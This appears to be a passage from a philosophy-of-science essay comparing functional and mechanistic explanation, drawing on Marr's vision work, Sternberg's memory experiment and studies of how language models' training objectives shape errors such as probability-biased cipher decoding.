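A mechanist can reply that naming the function only states what needs explaining. Nanda and colleagues, for example, already knew that their network returned a + b mod 113 before they explained how. Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, report that most interpreters read Marr's highest level this way and think the real explanation begins with the algorithm.

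Shagrir and Bechtel agree that the computational level specifies the phenomenon without describing how the system produces it, so they deny that it is a mechanism sketch. But they think it also explains why the mechanism suits its task. Their main example is depth perception, for which the visual system must match each point in the left eye's image with the point in the right eye's image that comes from the same object. With four dots in each image, there are 16 possible pairs, and only four are correct. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio proposed that the visual system looks for a matching in which each dot has at most one partner and the distance between partners' positions in the two images changes smoothly across almost all of the image.

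An algorithm can explain how the brain finds such a matching, but not why it is the correct one. It is correct because a point on an object is in only one place at a time and most surfaces are smooth compared with their distance from us. In a world of spiky objects, the same brain could carry out the same steps and get the depths wrong. The mechanism would be the same in both worlds, so it can't fully explain why we see depth correctly in ours.

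Mechanists can answer that this is true of many ordinary capacities. A key opens a door partly because of the shape of the lock, and nobody thinks this requires a special kind of explanation. But if that answer is right, a description of every neuron and nothing outside the skull also leaves out something relevant to why we see depth correctly.

Shagrir and Bechtel don't think scientists can settle what the task is before studying the mechanism. Marr treated vision as one task, but researchers who studied the brain found two main visual pathways, one mostly for recognising objects and the other for locating them and acting on them. They learned from studying the mechanism that there were at least two tasks.

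### Rumana's argument from tasks

Rumana uses the idea of a task to say exactly where functional analysis and mechanistic explanation might part. She agrees with Piccinini and Craver that leaving out the objects doesn't make functional analysis a separate kind of explanation, at least for single events. If it is separate, it must describe something that isn't part of the mechanism at all. Her argument, applied to Sternberg's memory experiment, runs as follows:

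1. Sternberg's participants almost always pulled the correct lever, and psychologists want to know how they managed it. What needs explaining is therefore that the responses met a standard, not just that they occurred.
2. The task sets this standard. The marks shown to the participant stand for digits, the digits denote numbers, the test number either is or isn't on the list, and the instructions settle which lever means "yes". None of these facts is a part of the participant or an event inside the participant.
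3. The participant goes through steps that line up with these facts: registering the marks, representing the numbers, checking the list, reaching a verdict and pulling a lever.
4. A functional analysis explains the correct responses by describing how the two sequences line up, whereas a mechanistic explanation describes only what happens in the participant.
5. If the task's standard doesn't depend on the mechanism, the two explanations therefore represent different things and differ in kind.

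Rumana defends only this conditional conclusion. She believes tasks are independent of mechanisms, but admits that this commits her to abstract things such as numbers and true propositions, which many philosophers of science reject.

A mechanist could deny the independence by identifying the task with what the mechanism in fact does, with what natural selection shaped it to do, or with what the participant intends when she intends to follow the instructions, since that intention is a state of the participant. A participant who always pulled the wrong lever for the number 7 would still be wrong, which counts against the first option. The second is plausible for seeing edges but not for pulling levers in response to digits. The third has trouble with someone who misheard the instructions and swapped the levers, because she would be doing what she intended and Sternberg would still count her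 responses as errors.

These cases suggest that Rumana doesn't need abstract objects to make the standard independent of the participant. It is enough that somebody else sets it. A mechanist can accept this and still say that Sternberg is also a mechanism and that his intentions are states of that mechanism.

The better reply is that functional analysis isn't mainly about correctness. Sternberg found that people seem to search the whole list, even after finding a match. Nobody could have derived this from the task, because people who stopped at a match would have been just as correct. Rumana acknowledges this, and treats his finding as a more detailed description of the mechanism than the task can provide. For that part of the analysis, we can still ask whether anything is missing when nobody knows which cells make the comparisons. Her argument therefore supports a difference in kind between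 explaining why people succeed and explaining how they do it, but psychologists' functional analyses usually include both.

Rumana's *Explaining Mechanism-Task Fit in Neuroscience* similarly distinguishes between explaining which features of a mechanism make success at a task possible and explaining which activities actually produce that success. She also criticises Shagrir and Bechtel for not separating a task from its solutions. On Marr's account, for example, the retina finds the edges of objects by looking for places where brightness changes most sharply. This method misses rounded edges and responds to glare, so it is only one imperfect solution to the task.

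### From the training objective to behaviour

Scientists have to infer what task the retina evolved to perform, and Rumana points out that Marr inferred it partly from the retina itself. Researchers know a language model's training objective exactly, because its developers chose it. The main objective is to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in text taken mostly from the internet. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, recommend reasoning from this objective to the model's behaviour, which we understand less well.

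McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, had already tried this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading models. They predicted that the models would be more accurate when the right answer was probable text, even on tasks where probability shouldn't matter. One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, for example, "stay" becomes "fgnl". Each coded message has only one correct decoding, however improbable that text is.

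They derived the prediction from Bayes' rule. For a given input, the most probable output is the one that maximises:

P(input | output) × P(output)

In decoding, the first factor measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how probable the answer is as text. If the model had learned the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer and the second would make no difference. But suppose it has learned the cipher only roughly, and assigns the correct but odd sentence a fit of 0.9 and a wrong but ordinary sentence a fit of 0.05. If the ordinary sentence is 100 times as probable as text, it has the higher product, 5 to 0.9.

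GPT-4 made mistakes of this kind. It decoded a message with a shift of 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". Its accuracy at decoding a shift of 13 was 51% for ordinary sentences and 13% for sentences that the researchers had made improbable by replacing some words and shuffling the order. Ku and colleagues cite a similar result for counting letters. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

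The apocalypse sentence also illustrates Rumana's point about standards. It decodes the text wrongly, but it is an ordinary sentence, the kind that next-word training favours. We call it a mistake because the user asked for a decoding, not because of anything in the weights. A mechanist who defines the task by the purpose of the training would have to say which training counts, since developers also train these models to follow instructions. McCoy and colleagues left that later training out of their analysis.

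This omission mattered more for o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024 after training it to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1 was much better than GPT-4 at decoding sentences, but still decoded 92% of the most probable ones and only 47% of the least probable. It also produced more reasoning text for improbable answers. When it formed acronyms from the second letters of words instead of the first, its accuracy hardly changed (99.9% against 100%), but it used far more reasoning text. The amount of reasoning text can therefore show which tasks are harder for a model, even when its accuracy is too high to show this.

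McCoy and colleagues concluded that we have to consider every kind of training a system has had. This is sensible, but it makes the explanation harder to test. Next-word prediction can explain the remaining gap and training in reasoning can explain the improvement, but nobody derived the size of the gap or the improvement from the training objectives.

A task can also fit more than one algorithm. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), models did better on shift ciphers when the hidden text was made of English words rather than nonsense words, as McCoy and colleagues would expect. But GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, got the second and third letters right as reliably as the first only when the text was English and the shift was 3. This suggests that it had memorised the coded forms of some English words for that shift. Next-word training could lead a model to memorise such pairs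 or to prefer probable answers, and we would need other evidence to tell how much each contributed.

### Learning from examples as a rational solution

Language models can also pick up a pattern from examples in their prompt, with no change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Given "sea: mer, dog: chien, house:", a model may continue with the French word for house. Earlier studies had found that models use different strategies for this in different experiments. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, asked why a model would learn one strategy and not another.

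They treated training as gradually changing how much weight a network gives to each strategy. A strategy gains weight if it predicts the training data well and loses weight if it is complex. The network's output should be the weighted average of the strategies' predictions. If one strategy has a weight of 0.8 and gives a certain next word a probability of 0.9, and another has a weight of 0.2 and gives it 0.4, the network should give it 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.8. Wurgaft and colleagues report that their model "almost perfectly predicts" the next-token predictions of transformers throughout training, without using the transformers' internal weights.

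The close fit doesn't show that the networks contain separate strategies and average them, because many algorithms could produce the same predictions. McCoy and colleagues likewise said they weren't claiming GPT-4 calculates the two factors in Bayes' rule. But Wurgaft and colleagues do offer an explanation of why training favoured one strategy over another, which we couldn't get from a list of the final weights.

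Their answer still depends on mechanisms, because a strategy's complexity matters only because it affects how easily this type of network learns the strategy. McCoy and colleagues also allow for mechanism. They follow the psychologist John Anderson, who characterised the problem a mind solves by its goal, its environment and its computational limits. For a language model, these correspond to the training objective, the training data and the architecture. Architecture is structural, so an explanation of this kind includes a summary of some structural facts.

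### When the system departs from the ideal

An ideal next-word predictor would decode every cipher correctly, because when a text asks for a decoding and then gives it, the correct decoding is the most probable continuation. McCoy and colleagues could predict errors only by assuming that a real network's knowledge of the cipher is imperfect. Given that assumption, we can infer from the objective that errors will lean towards probable text, but not how imperfect the network's knowledge is, or why GPT-4 decoded 13% of the improbable sentences rather than 40%.

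Researchers may also have to discover a model's prior probabilities. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a way to do this. The experimenters gave models strings of random letters and asked which of the 26 possible alphabet shifts had produced them. Random letters contain no evidence about the shift, so any stable preference for particular shifts must come from the model.

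Ku and colleagues think departures from the ideal are valuable because they show which behaviour we need to explain by algorithms or by the network's physical workings. For example, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to an event happening and to it not happening often did not add up to 1. Probability theory can show that this is a mistake, but cannot explain why GPT-4 makes it.
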